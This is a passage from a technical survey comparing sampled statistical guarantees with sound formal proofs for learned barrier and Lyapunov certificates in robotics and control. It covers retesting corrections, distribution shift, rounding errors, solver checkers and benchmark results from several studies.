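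But only the 100 runs were independent, and with N = 100 the formula gives ε = 0.129, more than ninety times as large. When Akella and Ames moved on to four robots and 200 steps per run, their ε halved to 0.0007, although they still used 100 runs. They also tested a four-legged robot in 50 runs of 15 seconds each and obtained ε = 0.0019 from 7,500 transitions. They recorded its state 1,000 times a second, so counting every record as a sample would have given ε = 0.00002 from the same 12.5 minutes of walking, while the 50 independent runs support only ε = 0.24.

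Their conclusion about the simulator was probably still right. In 50,000 further simulated runs, the share of unsafe ones was about zero. If none of those runs failed, they alone would justify ε = 0.0003.

### Repeated attempts and reused samples

The parameter β covers a single attempt. Suppose a finished certificate has a violation probability just above ε, and an engineer repeats the test with new samples until the certificate passes. With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, each test takes 2,995 samples, and the certificate has about a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests. Retraining the certificate between tests gives bad certificates just as many chances to pass.

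Dividing β by the number of attempts R corrects for retesting and adds about ln(R)/ε samples to each test. For ε = 0.001, β = 10⁻⁶ and a thousand attempts, the sample count N rises from 13,809 to 20,713. An engineer who doesn't know R in advance can use β/(k(k+1)) for attempt number k, because these shares add up to β.

Automated training makes the correction more important. Wu and colleagues state their theorems in the form "with confidence 1−β, if the procedure accepts, the bound holds". The 1−β includes the cases where the procedure rejects, so it is not the probability that an accepted certificate is good. If a training method finds a certificate meeting ε once in a million runs, and each run's result is tested with β = 0.001, a million runs would yield about one good certificate and up to 1,000 bad ones that pass. With β = 10⁻¹², the chance that any bad certificate passes in those million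 runs is at most one in a million, and each test needs only four times as many samples.

Dividing β is not enough if the attempts reuse the same samples. An engineer who retrains after seeing which test states failed, and then tests on those states again, has fitted the certificate to those states. Wu and colleagues correct the same mistake in an earlier theorem. Its proof applied the scenario approach once to the states and once to the times, but used the same sampled times in both steps, and this dependence invalidated the guarantee. Their own proof uses Markov's inequality and a fresh set of random disturbances for the second step.

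### When operation follows a different distribution

The sampled guarantee concerns new states from P, the distribution of the samples. In operation the states follow some other distribution Q, which is rarely known exactly. If the density q of Q is nowhere more than M times the density p of P, then for the violating set A,

Q(A) = ∫_A q(x) dx ≤ M ∫_A p(x) dx = M·P(A) ≤ Mε.

If q is at most three times p everywhere in the domain, the violation probability can therefore at most triple. No tighter bound is possible without knowing where A lies, because A may lie entirely where q is M times p.

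Starting regions are often much smaller than the domain. Suppose P is uniform over the domain and Q is uniform over a starting region one-twentieth as wide on every axis. The region fills 1/20ⁿ of the domain's volume, so M = 20ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the bound Mε is 0.4 for n = 2. For n = 3 it is 8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For n = 10, M is about 10¹³, and keeping Mε below 1% would take 1.4 × 10¹⁶ samples.

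Sampling the starting region directly makes M equal to 1 for the starting states. Smaller mismatches between P and Q are harder to remove, and their effects on M multiply across dimensions. If P is a normal distribution in n independent variables and Q differs only in having standard deviations 10% smaller, then M = (1/0.9)ⁿ, which is 2.9 for n = 10 and 8.2 for n = 20. If Q's standard deviations are even slightly larger than P's, the ratio q/p grows without limit in the tails, so no finite M exists.

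In that case, the violation probability under Q is still at most ε + D, where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. This bound needs no density ratio, but D is usually much larger than ε. With ε = 0.001 and D = 0.05, the bound is 5.1%, and more samples from P will not lower it much.

### One state or a whole trajectory

The safety argument for a barrier certificate requires that B not rise at any step of the trajectory, so a single visited state where B rises can break it. A small probability of failure per state therefore doesn't imply a small probability of failure per trajectory.

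Suppose a trajectory visits T states, each with marginal distribution P. By the union bound, the probability that at least one lies in the violating set is at most Tε. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 10% for 100 states and 100%, which is uninformative, for 1,000.

The visited states all follow P only if one step of the system leaves P unchanged, which is rarely true of a uniform distribution over the domain. For example, suppose x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) in n variables, starting uniformly in a cube around the origin. After k steps the states are uniform in a cube whose sides are 0.9^k as long, so the density ratio is M = 0.9^(−kn). M would grow faster if the system settled faster. After 20 steps, M is 68 for n = 2 and 1.4 × 10⁹ for n = 10.

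Wu and colleagues give a one-state guarantee for systems with random disturbances. They draw states uniformly from the safe set and, in most of their examples, aim to show with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that at least 95% of these states have at least a 95% chance of staying safe for one more step. They propose applying the guarantee again at each step, but it covers uniformly drawn states, and after the first step the states are no longer uniformly distributed. Even if a trajectory visits only states that meet the 95% bound, it is guaranteed only a 0.6% chance of staying safe for 100 steps. The real chance may be much higher. In one two-variable example, they simulated a thousand next states from each of a million starting states, and all the next states were safe.

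Sampling whole trajectories, as Rickard and colleagues do, avoids both the factor T and the assumption about P, because a trajectory counts as one violation however many of its steps fail. For 100 steps, a finished certificate and β = 10⁻⁶, bounding the violation probability at 1% per trajectory takes 1,375 trajectories, or 137,500 simulated steps. Reaching 1% through the union bound takes 138,148 separate states. The two methods need almost the same amount of simulation, but the trajectory bound holds for any dynamics.

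The guarantee covers only T steps, the length of the sampled trajectories. The barrier condition that Rickard and colleagues use allows V to rise at every step by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the starting set and its lowest value on the unsafe set. These rises cannot close the gap in T steps but could in more, so even a certificate that met the condition on every possible trajectory would prove safety for only T steps.

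### The model behind a proof

A sound proof requires no probability distribution or independent samples. Its conclusion is about the equations ẋ = f(x), so it applies to a machine only to the extent that the equations describe the machine.

The Robotarium also shows how this can fail. After the test passed in the simulator, Akella and Ames repeated it on the physical robots, again with 100 random starts and goals. In one run h became negative, and the fitted γ was −3.057. The failure rate in the simulator was near zero, so one failure in 100 runs would be very unlikely if the robots behaved as simulated. A proof from the simulator's equations would not have predicted the failure either.

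According to Samari and colleagues, accurate models are often unavailable, and existing models tend to be either simplified or too complex to use. Engineers can instead fit a model to data, but the mismatch between the fitted model and the real system is hard to quantify.

If a bound on that mismatch is known, a proof can take it into account. Suppose that the true system is ẋ = −x + x³ + w, where w is an unknown error of at most 0.1 in size. For V = ½x²,

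V̇ = −x²(1 − x²) + xw ≤ −|x|·(|x|(1 − x²) − 0.1),

which is negative for |x| between 0.102 and 0.945. The proof now shows that a state starting within 0.945 of the origin ends up within 0.102 of it. It no longer shows that the state reaches the origin, and the certified region is slightly smaller than before.

The bound of 0.1 on w has to hold at every state, though, and it has to come from measurements. Finite data can establish such a bound only with a Lipschitz constant or a statistical argument, as with the certificate itself. If the argument is statistical, the final guarantee has a β and possibly an ε, however rigorous the verifier is.

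### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order of operations from one run to the next, so the result may change too.

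*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point errors to construct adversarial images, inputs designed to cause a wrong answer, for verified image classifiers. If an attacker can also change the network's structure or weights, rounding in CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, can lead to a wrong verdict.

More recent verifiers still have this problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness (correct bounds on the output under exact arithmetic) from practical soundness (correct bounds on the output the deployed computer gives). They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation.

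These are deliberate attacks, and rounding is much less likely to matter for an honestly trained certificate with a wide margin. Rounding makes the controller's output on the real machine differ slightly from the modelled one, which acts like a small error w and can have its own margin. It can also make the verifier's bounds slightly wrong, which a verifier can prevent by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

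Rounding error needs the most care when margins are thin. The six-variable quadrotor proof uses a band of V from 0.2 to 0.20001, which contains only about 670 numbers in the 32-bit format, so rounding error accumulated over many operations could be as wide as the whole band.

### Errors in the solver

A verifier is also a large program that may contain mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, a 2025 paper, describes a mature verifier as a complex library for several platforms and calls direct verification of such software close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

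Anyone can check a counterexample by evaluating the inequality at the state the solver returns. The claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Marabou, an SMT-based verifier for neural networks, supports that claim with a tree of case splits and a small calculation at the end of each branch.

The two-unit network B(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1 from the previous section illustrates the calculation. A counterexample is an x with B(x) ≤ 0. When both units are off, B = 0.1, and when both are on, B = 0.6, so neither case contains a counterexample. When only the first unit is on, B = x + 0.1 and x ≥ 0. A counterexample must then satisfy x + 0.1 ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0, and adding these gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The Farkas lemma guarantees that whenever a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with non-negative weights gives a contradiction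 of this kind. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the branches cover every case.

According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of the proof tree depends heavily on the number of splits, which could be exponential in the number of neurons, and storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks.

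The checker can also have faults. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that Marabou's built-in C++ checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a separate checker in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Marabou's proofs cover piecewise-linear activations, so a tanh certificate or dynamics with a sine would need a different kind of proof. The same paper predicts that the newer solvers that give probabilistic guarantees will also have the problem of missing proofs.

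### Tolerances and specifications

To handle the equilibrium, where V cannot decrease, Li and colleagues add a small tolerance in their tutorial and check

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + 0.1V(x(k)) < 10⁻⁶.

This rearranges to V(x(k+1)) < 0.9V(x(k)) + 10⁻⁶. As long as a trajectory stays in the checked domain, repeating the step brings V down towards 10⁻⁵, and the proof gives no information about behavior below that level. For V = ½|x|², the state ends up within about 0.0045 of the equilibrium, which is close enough for most machines. Without the 0.1V term, the inequality would let V rise by almost 10⁻⁶ at every step, or by about 1 over a million steps.

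Both methods also depend on someone writing down the right inequalities. The barrier for the four-legged robot requires only that its position stay at least 0.35 from each of four fixed obstacles, at checks 0.1 seconds apart. A robot that falls over in open space meets this requirement. No number of samples would reveal this mistake, and neither would a proof. Similarly, the proof for the eight-variable benchmark was sound even though the benchmark's unsafe set lay outside the domain.

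### Data from the real machine

Samples can come from the real system, an advantage of sampling that better verifiers can't remove. A proof needs either equations or a bound on the model error. Akella and Ames needed no equations for the four-legged robot or its controller, and their hardware runs exposed the Robotarium failure directly. Wu and colleagues likewise need only a system they can run, such as a driving simulator, without the Lipschitz constants that earlier methods for unknown random systems required.

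The advantage is smaller when the samples come from a simulator. The guarantee then has the same gap between model and machine as a proof, in addition to ε and β. A simulator can still be more detailed than any model a verifier can handle, which is a good reason to sample from it.

Runs on the real machine are slow and can be dangerous, because testing states near the edge of the safe set may push the machine over it. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the barrier the same negative value at every unsafe state. If the next state is predicted to be unsafe, the test can use that value without carrying out the step, though this requires some way of making the prediction.

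At 15 seconds a run, the 13,809 runs needed for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶ take about 58 hours. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and the same β, the required runs would take six and a half years. Wear and repairs would change the machine, and therefore the distribution P, long before the test ended.

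## The two methods measured on test systems

Most of the sample and cell counts so far come from formulas. Kong and colleagues measured what each method required on the same systems, which had two to ten state variables.

### One family of systems from two to ten variables

Random noise acts on all of Kong and colleagues' test systems, so a certificate has to show that, from every state in a starting box, the system reaches a goal region before an unsafe region with probability at least 95%. Five of the six tests use geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise on each variable is proportional to its size. A linear drift pulls every variable towards zero and couples it to its neighbours in a chain, so the researchers could add variables without changing the form of the equations. The domain runs from −100 to 100 on every axis, the goal is the cube from −25 to 25, and the starting box is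 10 wide. The sixth test is an inverted pendulum with two variables and a neural controller from earlier work.

For the proofs, Kong and colleagues used a version of certified training that regularly splits the cells with the worst bounds and merges neighbouring cells that pass with a wide margin, so the number of cells grows more slowly. For the sampled guarantee, they refitted the last layer of a trained network to N = 10⁶ states, with β = 10⁻⁹. The table gives averages over five runs.

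| System | n | Units in second hidden layer | Cells in proof | Time for proof | Time for sampling | ε from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 16 | 9,227 | 423 s | 30 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Brownian | 2 | 64 | 607 | 14 s | 92 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Brownian | 3 | 64 | 7,319 | 640 s | 93 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Brownian | 4 | 16 | 61,228 | 4,241 s | 31 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Brownian | 5 | 16 | 342,208 | 114,282 s | 31 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
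| Brownian | 10 | 64 | not attempted | not attempted | 94 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Each added variable multiplied the number of cells by about 12, then 8, then 5.6, and the time for a proof rose from 14 seconds to almost 32 hours. Kong and colleagues put the practical limit at about five variables. If every further variable multiplied the cells by only 5.6, ten variables would need about 1.9 billion cells. At the five-variable rate of three cells per second, the proof would take 20 years.

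The sampling times hardly depend on n. They and ε increase with the width of the second hidden layer, whose outputs are the features in the linear program. The five-variable system has a smaller ε than the two-variable Brownian system because its network has 16 features instead of 64.

For the two-variable Brownian system, the proof was about six times faster than sampling and gave a stronger guarantee. With only 10⁵ states, sampling took 9.5 seconds, slightly less than the proof, but ε was ten times larger. Someone who knows the equations of a system this small has little reason to sample it. At five variables, however, sampling took 31 seconds and the proof took 32 hours.

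Training with bounds also reduced the computation needed for the proofs. An earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues trains the certificate on samples, then divides the domain into cells. It needed 92,911 cells for the two-variable Brownian system and ran out of memory on the three-variable one after 434,186 cells.

### What the two outputs mean

The proof shows that, from each starting state, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 95%. This probability comes only from the noise that acts on the system.

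The sampled result includes β and ε in addition to the probability of reaching the goal safely. That probability is at least 1 − 1/b when a valid certificate reaches the level b on the unsafe set. For the ten-variable system, Kong and colleagues report 0.999994. Although this is higher than 95%, it holds only if the inequalities are also satisfied on the violating set, as they acknowledge. If a violating set exists, the theorem gives no lower bound on the probability of success.

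The two figures also differ because certified training stopped at its 95% target, while the linear program maximized b. With ten times as many samples, the reported 1 − 1/b for the ten-variable system rose from 0.99994 to 0.999994, but more constraints should lower the largest feasible b on average, so something other than the sample size must have changed.

### Why the samples come from a mixture

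In ten dimensions, the starting box fills about 10⁻¹³ of the domain and the unsafe region about 10⁻⁹. A million uniform samples would almost certainly miss both. The program would then contain no constraint V(x) ≥ b, so b could grow without limit.

Kong and colleagues therefore draw each state from the starting box, the goal or the unsafe region with probability 0.1 each, and from the rest of the domain with probability 0.7. The theorem allows any distribution, but ε now refers to this mixture. Dividing ε by the probability of drawing from a region gives the limit on violations within that region. For the ten-variable system, up to 0.13% of the starting box, up to 0.13% of the unsafe region and up to 0.019% of the rest of the domain may violate the inequalities.

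A cube that fills 0.019% of a ten-dimensional domain has sides 42% as long as the domain's. Here that is 85 units, which is wider than the goal. Such a cube could contain the entire starting box, so every trajectory would have to cross states where the certificate need not decrease on average.

The mixture may also leave a gap at the edge of the domain. The task defines the faces of the cube as unsafe because a trajectory that crosses them leaves the region the certificate covers. Uniform samples never land exactly on a face because a face has no volume. Unless the software samples the faces separately, V could be low there and ε would not reflect it.

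The sampled check can reject a certificate, though, and it rejected every network until Kong and colleagues refitted the last layer.

### What the comparison leaves open

Certified training ran on a recent AMD desktop processor with 128 GB of memory, while the sampling method ran on a single thread of an older Intel processor with 32 GB. Certified training therefore had the better hardware, and the gap at five variables would be wider on equal machines.

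However, the sampling times probably leave out the initial training of the network. They grow almost exactly in proportion to N, from 9.5 to 94 seconds for the ten-variable system, and a substantial fixed training time would break that proportion. The second hidden layer also had 16 units for the four- and five-variable systems but 64 for the smaller Brownian systems, so the proofs would probably have slowed down even more with a constant width.

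The choice of system matters more than any of these. For this Brownian family, the expected rate of change of |x|² is −2.96|x|² for every n. The drift contributes −3|x|², since the couplings between neighbours cancel, and the noise adds 0.04|x|². So |x|² falls on average everywhere except at the origin, in any dimension, which makes the condition that is usually hardest to satisfy easy here. But the certificate also has to separate the starting box from the unsafe set, and |x|² alone does not do this. With four variables, the far corner of the starting box is 113 from the origin, while the nearest face of the domain is only 100 away.

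Nonlinear systems took much longer. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together, using bounds. For a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, this took 82,071 seconds and used 167,411 cells, compared with 640 seconds and 7,319 cells for the three-variable Brownian system. Some of the extra time went into finding a controller. The aircraft's certificate is probably also harder to bound, because its equations contain lift, drag and the sines of several angles.

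They report no sampled certificate for the aircraft, and the pendulum is the only nonlinear system on which they tried both methods. The ten-variable result shows that the linear program doesn't become harder as n grows, but the results on the Brownian family don't show whether 64 features would be enough for a ten-variable aircraft.

### A certificate against a plain test

For a system without noise, an engineer can skip the certificate and count how many of N random trajectories are unsafe. Rickard and colleagues compared this test with their certificates on the same systems, using N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

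Their main benchmark is a linear system with two variables and a horizon of 100 steps. The certificate is a network with 51 weights. They certified three properties: reaching a goal, avoiding an unsafe set, and doing both. They then enlarged the unsafe set so that about 1.1% of the trajectories entered it. They also tested a linear system with eight variables.

| Test | ε with certificate | Time | ε from direct test | Time |
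|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, reach the goal | 0.026 | 16,597 s | 0.018 | 2.5 s |
| n = 2, stay safe | 0.052 | 7,924 s | 0.018 | 7 s |
| n = 2, reach the goal safely | 0.037 | 20,120 s | 0.018 | 7 s |
| n = 2, some trajectories unsafe | 0.388 | 17,971 s | 0.042 | 3.2 s |
| n = 8, stay safe | 0.019 | 0.27 s | 0.018 | 2.3 s |

The direct test gave the smaller ε in all five cases, and on the two-variable system it took seconds while the certificates took hours. The certificate was faster only on the eight-variable system, where the starting and unsafe sets are easy to separate.

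These figures are from the journal version. In the preprint, Rickard and colleagues gave 0.026, 0.044 and 0.035 for the first three certificates and 0.011 for the direct test. The direct figure changed because the journal version divides β by N to allow for every possible number of unsafe trajectories. With no failures, ε then solves (1−ε)^1000 = 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁵. The division isn't needed, since the exact confidence limit already holds when the number of failures is random. The fair figure for the direct test is therefore 0.011, and the certificates compare slightly worse than in the table. For the partly unsafe system, the same correction lowers 0.042 to about 0.033.

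The certificate has to be weaker evidence about trajectories than a direct check of whether they are safe. If its conditions on the starting and unsafe sets hold, any unsafe trajectory must violate the condition on how V changes, but a safe trajectory can violate it too. The probability of violating the certificate is therefore at least the probability of being unsafe. The bound on the probability of violation also has to account for fitting the network to the same data.

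The partly unsafe system shows how large the second effect can be. Its ε of 0.388 corresponds to a compression set of about 300 trajectories, although only about 11 of the 1,000 were unsafe, so training discarded many safe trajectories to remove a few unsafe ones. Fresh trajectories showed no violations for the first three certificates, so most of their ε also comes from fitting. Rickard and colleagues find that this contribution becomes marginal when N is large enough.

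### What a sampled certificate adds

Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that the direct test is a valid alternative for someone who only wants the guarantee. They argue that the certificate is still useful because it turns a property of whole trajectories into a function of the state, and this function could later help to design controllers. They plan to pursue controller design in future work, so their experiments do not yet test that use.

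A test returns one percentage for the whole starting set, while a certificate has a value V at every state. A monitor can therefore compute V while the machine runs and raise an alarm if V climbs towards its level on the unsafe set. The monitor is only as reliable as the certificate, which may be wrong on about one trajectory in twenty when ε = 0.052.

A certificate could also support a conclusion about unlimited time, which no finite simulation can. Rickard and colleagues' certificates cover only the same 100 steps as the test, but Kong and colleagues' inequalities have no time limit. If they hold everywhere, the bound on the chance of success applies however long the system takes to reach the goal.

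For noisy systems with known equations, a certificate can also remove the need to simulate rare failures. Showing by direct simulation that a system fails with probability below 6 × 10⁻⁶, with β = 10⁻⁹, would take about 3.5 million runs without a failure. Kong and colleagues' program reached the same bound for a ten-variable system by evaluating formulas at a million states, without running the system. Unlike a bound from simulation, theirs depends on the violating set being empty.

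A verifier can also check the certificate later, whereas even a million successful simulations don't provide an inequality to prove. If the aim is a proof, the sampled certificate is a candidate for verification, and its ε measures how promising that candidate is.

### Learned safe sets in six and nine variables

Lin and Bansal combined the two ideas in 2023. They used a network to learn a function of the state, but tested it with simulated trajectories and did not check any inequalities. Their work belongs to Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the set of states from which a system can avoid danger. Each state's value is the smallest distance to danger along the best available trajectory, and the state is safe if that value is positive.

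The value function solves a partial differential equation. The traditional method solves it on a grid over the state space, which Lin and Bansal consider impractical beyond five variables. At 100 points per axis, nine variables would need 10¹⁸ grid points. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, instead trains a network to satisfy the equation at sampled states. The network can be wrong, so the states it labels safe need to be checked.

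An earlier method of Lin and Bansal raised the threshold on the learned value until no sampled state above it was unsafe. A single unsafe state with a high value could therefore exclude a large part of the safe set. Their later method accepts some unsafe samples and accounts for them in the bound. For three vehicles that must not collide, a system with nine state variables, the earlier method certified a volume of 0.56 at ε = 10⁻⁵, or at most 10 unsafe states per million. The later method certified a volume of 0.81, 45% more, but at ε = 0.00026, or 260 per million.

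They then retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated trajectories, penalizing overestimates of safety much more than underestimates. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, retraining increased the certified volume from 0.782 to 0.800 for the three vehicles, and from 0.334 to 0.366 for a rocket with six state variables that has to reach a landing zone. When they added no-go zones near the landing zone, the original network had no certifiable set at this ε, and the retrained one had a set with a volume of 0.19.

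The very small β also makes it possible to test many thresholds to find the largest set that meets a given ε. If the thresholds are fixed in advance, testing a thousand of them raises the total failure probability from 10⁻¹⁶ to at most 10⁻¹³, even if all the tests use the same samples.

Since no grid solution exists for nine variables, nobody knows the true safe set. If the certified volume is 0.8, the remaining states may be unsafe, or the network may be too conservative there. The results are also specific to the learned controller, and a better controller might make more states safe.

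### Later work on learned reachability

Learning the value function remains difficult. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that DeepReach uses data inefficiently and struggles particularly with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints. Several groups, including Feng, Qiu and Bansal in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), are working on better training. *Contract2Reach* (2026) applies dynamic programming to the same high-dimensional problem.

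In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) use sampled guarantees while the system runs. They test this in a simulated race with twelve state variables, where a drone has to overtake an opponent safely. A learned controller flies the drone while the state is in a certified region. Outside that region, a slower controller that plans with a model takes over and steers the drone back.

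The method builds the certified region in two stages. Before the race, it draws pairs of nearby starting states, applies the same sequence of inputs to both, and records the largest distance between the two trajectories at each time step. This distance is the safety margin a trajectory needs for its neighbours to probably be safe too. The resulting region is conservative, so during the race the drone samples states in a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge. If a simulated trajectory from one of these states fails, the ball shrinks to exclude that state and the drone draws a new batch. When a whole batch succeeds, the ball counts as certified.

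In simulations by Smith and colleagues, this scheme succeeded more often than the baseline methods, but its guarantees are weaker than they look. The ball may go through several batches before one passes, so β should cover all the attempts. They leave certifying the whole procedure to future work. Their first-stage bound also lets the distance at each time step exceed its limit with probability up to ε, but then applies the same ε to all the time steps together. A union bound would multiply ε by the number of steps.

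Even so, the drone can use the certified region to decide when to switch controllers, which it could not do with only a single failure rate from tests of the whole race.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) gives a sound proof for the same kind of network. It proves an upper bound on the training loss over the whole domain, which limits how far the network can be from satisfying the equation at any state. If the network satisfies the equation to within an error of e everywhere, its value is wrong by at most e times the length of the time horizon. Shifting the threshold by that amount in each direction gives one set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and another guaranteed to lie inside it. The probabilistic methods don't guarantee such sets, but CARe has to check the whole domain to prove its bound.

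### The missing experiment

In all three studies, the sampling effort depended on the accuracy required and on how hard the function was to fit, but did not clearly depend on the number of state variables. Kong and colleagues' linear programs took as long for ten variables as for two. Rickard and colleagues' eight-variable certificate was the quickest in their table, while the two-variable ones took hours. Lin and Bansal could test nine variables as easily as six because each sample is one simulation. Only Kong and colleagues also measured sound proof, and their proofs stopped at five variables.

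The sampled guarantees are therefore most useful above about five or six variables, where there is no proof to compare them with. Below that, both methods work, but Kong and colleagues compared certificates for different networks, because certified training and last-layer refitting each produced its own. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether a certificate with ε = 10⁻⁴ usually has a tiny violating set or none. Vertovec and colleagues ran two tools on identical networks, but both tools were sound.

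The missing experiment would use both methods, on the same machine, to check one set of trained certificates for nonlinear systems with two to six variables. For every certificate that passes the sampled test, the verifier would either prove it or return a state where it fails. The results would show how often a certificate that passes the sampled test is valid. For the invalid ones, they would also show where the violating set lies and how wide it is, which the value of ε does not determine.

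## Combining partial proof with sampling

An engineer can also use both methods on one certificate. Sampling finds most failures with little compute, and a proof can cover the states that the samples miss. How much of the final guarantee remains probabilistic depends on how the engineer combines them.

### Training on counterexamples

Counterexample-guided training alternates between training a certificate and calling a solver, and adds each failing state the solver finds to the training set. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents this loop as an instance of the general pipeline for neural barrier certificates. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but notes that it works for Lyapunov functions, barrier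 certificates and more complex certificates.

For ½x² on |x| ≤ 1.01, a solver finds the failing states near ±1 that 100 random samples often miss. No function passes at x = 1, so retraining cannot help and the engineer has to shrink the domain. On |x| ≤ 0.99, the next solver call completes the proof.

Most loops call the solver only when projected gradient descent finds no failure. But gradient descent searches only near its starting points, and the solver needs much more computation to find any failures that the search misses.

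*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient search with a search for box-shaped regions where the certificate fails. The algorithm draws random states, labels each by whether it violates the certificate, and trains many decision trees on the labels. Each tree cuts the domain into boxes, and the algorithm keeps the boxes that the trees consistently label as violating. It draws new states from these boxes, discards those that pass an exact check, and trains the certificate on the rest. After several rounds without a new violation, a mixed-integer solver attempts the proof.

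The table gives averages over three training runs. A safe state is one from which the simulated system broke no constraint in 100 steps under a fixed controller.

| System | n | Safe states certified, gradient search | Safe states certified, box search | Total time, gradient search | Total time, box search | Final proof, box search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s | 2.6 s |
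| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s | 52 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s | 5.1 s |
| Race car | 4 | none | 61.6% | timeout | 1,729 s | 9.0 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s | 69.5 s |

The time saved on the robot arm is uncertain. With gradient search, the standard deviation of the total time was 10,340 seconds, more than the mean, so one slow run probably accounts for most of the difference.

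Clement and colleagues also tried uniform random states in place of the boxes. On the pendulum, training took 1,934 rounds instead of 1,563. On the six-variable arm, it produced no verified certificate in 5,000 rounds, while the box search needed about 2,100. This is probably because uniform samples find fewer violations as training succeeds. Once the violating set has shrunk to a millionth of the domain, a million uniform states contain one violation on average.

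When the loop ends in a proof, the guarantee has no ε and no β. The samples affect only how long the search takes, so they can come from any distribution, and the engineer can reuse them. But the loop may not end in a proof. Clement and colleagues' algorithm also returns its current network when it runs out of rounds, so the user must check how the run ended.

The verifier still requires exponential computation. These proofs were fast partly because the certificates had only two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and the discrete-time condition contains no gradient. The cart-pole proof took five seconds, compared with 21 hours for the continuous-time proof described earlier. The proofs apply only to learned models of the dynamics.

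### Sampling the cells that a proof leaves undecided

A branch-and-bound run that hits its time limit has usually proved the inequalities on much of the domain. The verifier in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) keeps a list of undecided regions and works until the list is empty or time runs out. The algorithm in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) returns "unknown" when it reaches its maximum depth. An engineer who saves the list of undecided regions can see where the proof is incomplete, which the result "unknown" does not show.

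If the verifier repeatedly halves cells of the state space, the volume of the undecided part is easy to compute. A cell produced by k splits fills 2⁻ᵏ of the domain, so 1,049 cells at depth 20 fill 0.1%. Verifiers that split on ReLU units leave regions whose volume is harder to compute. To sample the undecided part uniformly, the engineer picks a cell with probability proportional to its volume, then picks a point uniformly at random inside it.

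Suppose 0.1% of the domain is undecided, and 13,809 fresh states from that part all satisfy the inequalities. By the bound for a finished certificate, at most 0.1% of the undecided part violates them, with β = 10⁻⁶. Write U for the undecided part and A for the violating set. Since A lies entirely inside U,

P(A) = P(U) · P(A | U) ≤ 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶.

Sampling the whole domain would take about 13.8 million states for the same bound. In general, leaving a fraction u undecided reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1/u. If the verifier resumes later and shrinks U, the old bound still holds, because the violating set has not changed.

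Even without samples, the partial proof shows that at most 0.1% of the domain violates the certificate, with no β. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses branch and bound in this way, sorting regions into safe, unsafe and undecided. The safe and unsafe regions give sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network's output is safe, and the undecided volume tends to zero with more iterations. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adapts branch and bound to the same kind of problem.

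The cell list also helps when the machine operates under a different distribution Q. The proved cells contribute no violations under any distribution, so Q(A) ≤ Q(U). An engineer can estimate Q(U) by recording how often the machine's state lands in an undecided cell, without needing a density ratio between Q and the sampling distribution.

A planner can treat undecided cells as obstacles, and a monitor can switch to a backup controller when the state approaches one. Neither is possible with ε alone, because it doesn't show where violations might occur. Sometimes the incomplete proof is a complete proof for a smaller region. If V > c on every undecided cell away from the equilibrium, then V decreases throughout the level set {V ≤ c} outside the excluded ball. For V = ½x² on |x| ≤ 1.01, the undecided cells cluster around ±1, so a slightly smaller interval needs no sampling.

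The effort needed to make u small still grows exponentially with the state dimension n. Suppose the margin falls to zero on a surface that cuts straight across the unit cube. Cells of side h that the surface crosses stay undecided. There are about (1/h)^(n−1) of them, with a total volume of about h, so an undecided fraction of 0.001 requires 1,000 cells for n = 2, 10⁹ for n = 4 and 10¹⁵ for n = 6.

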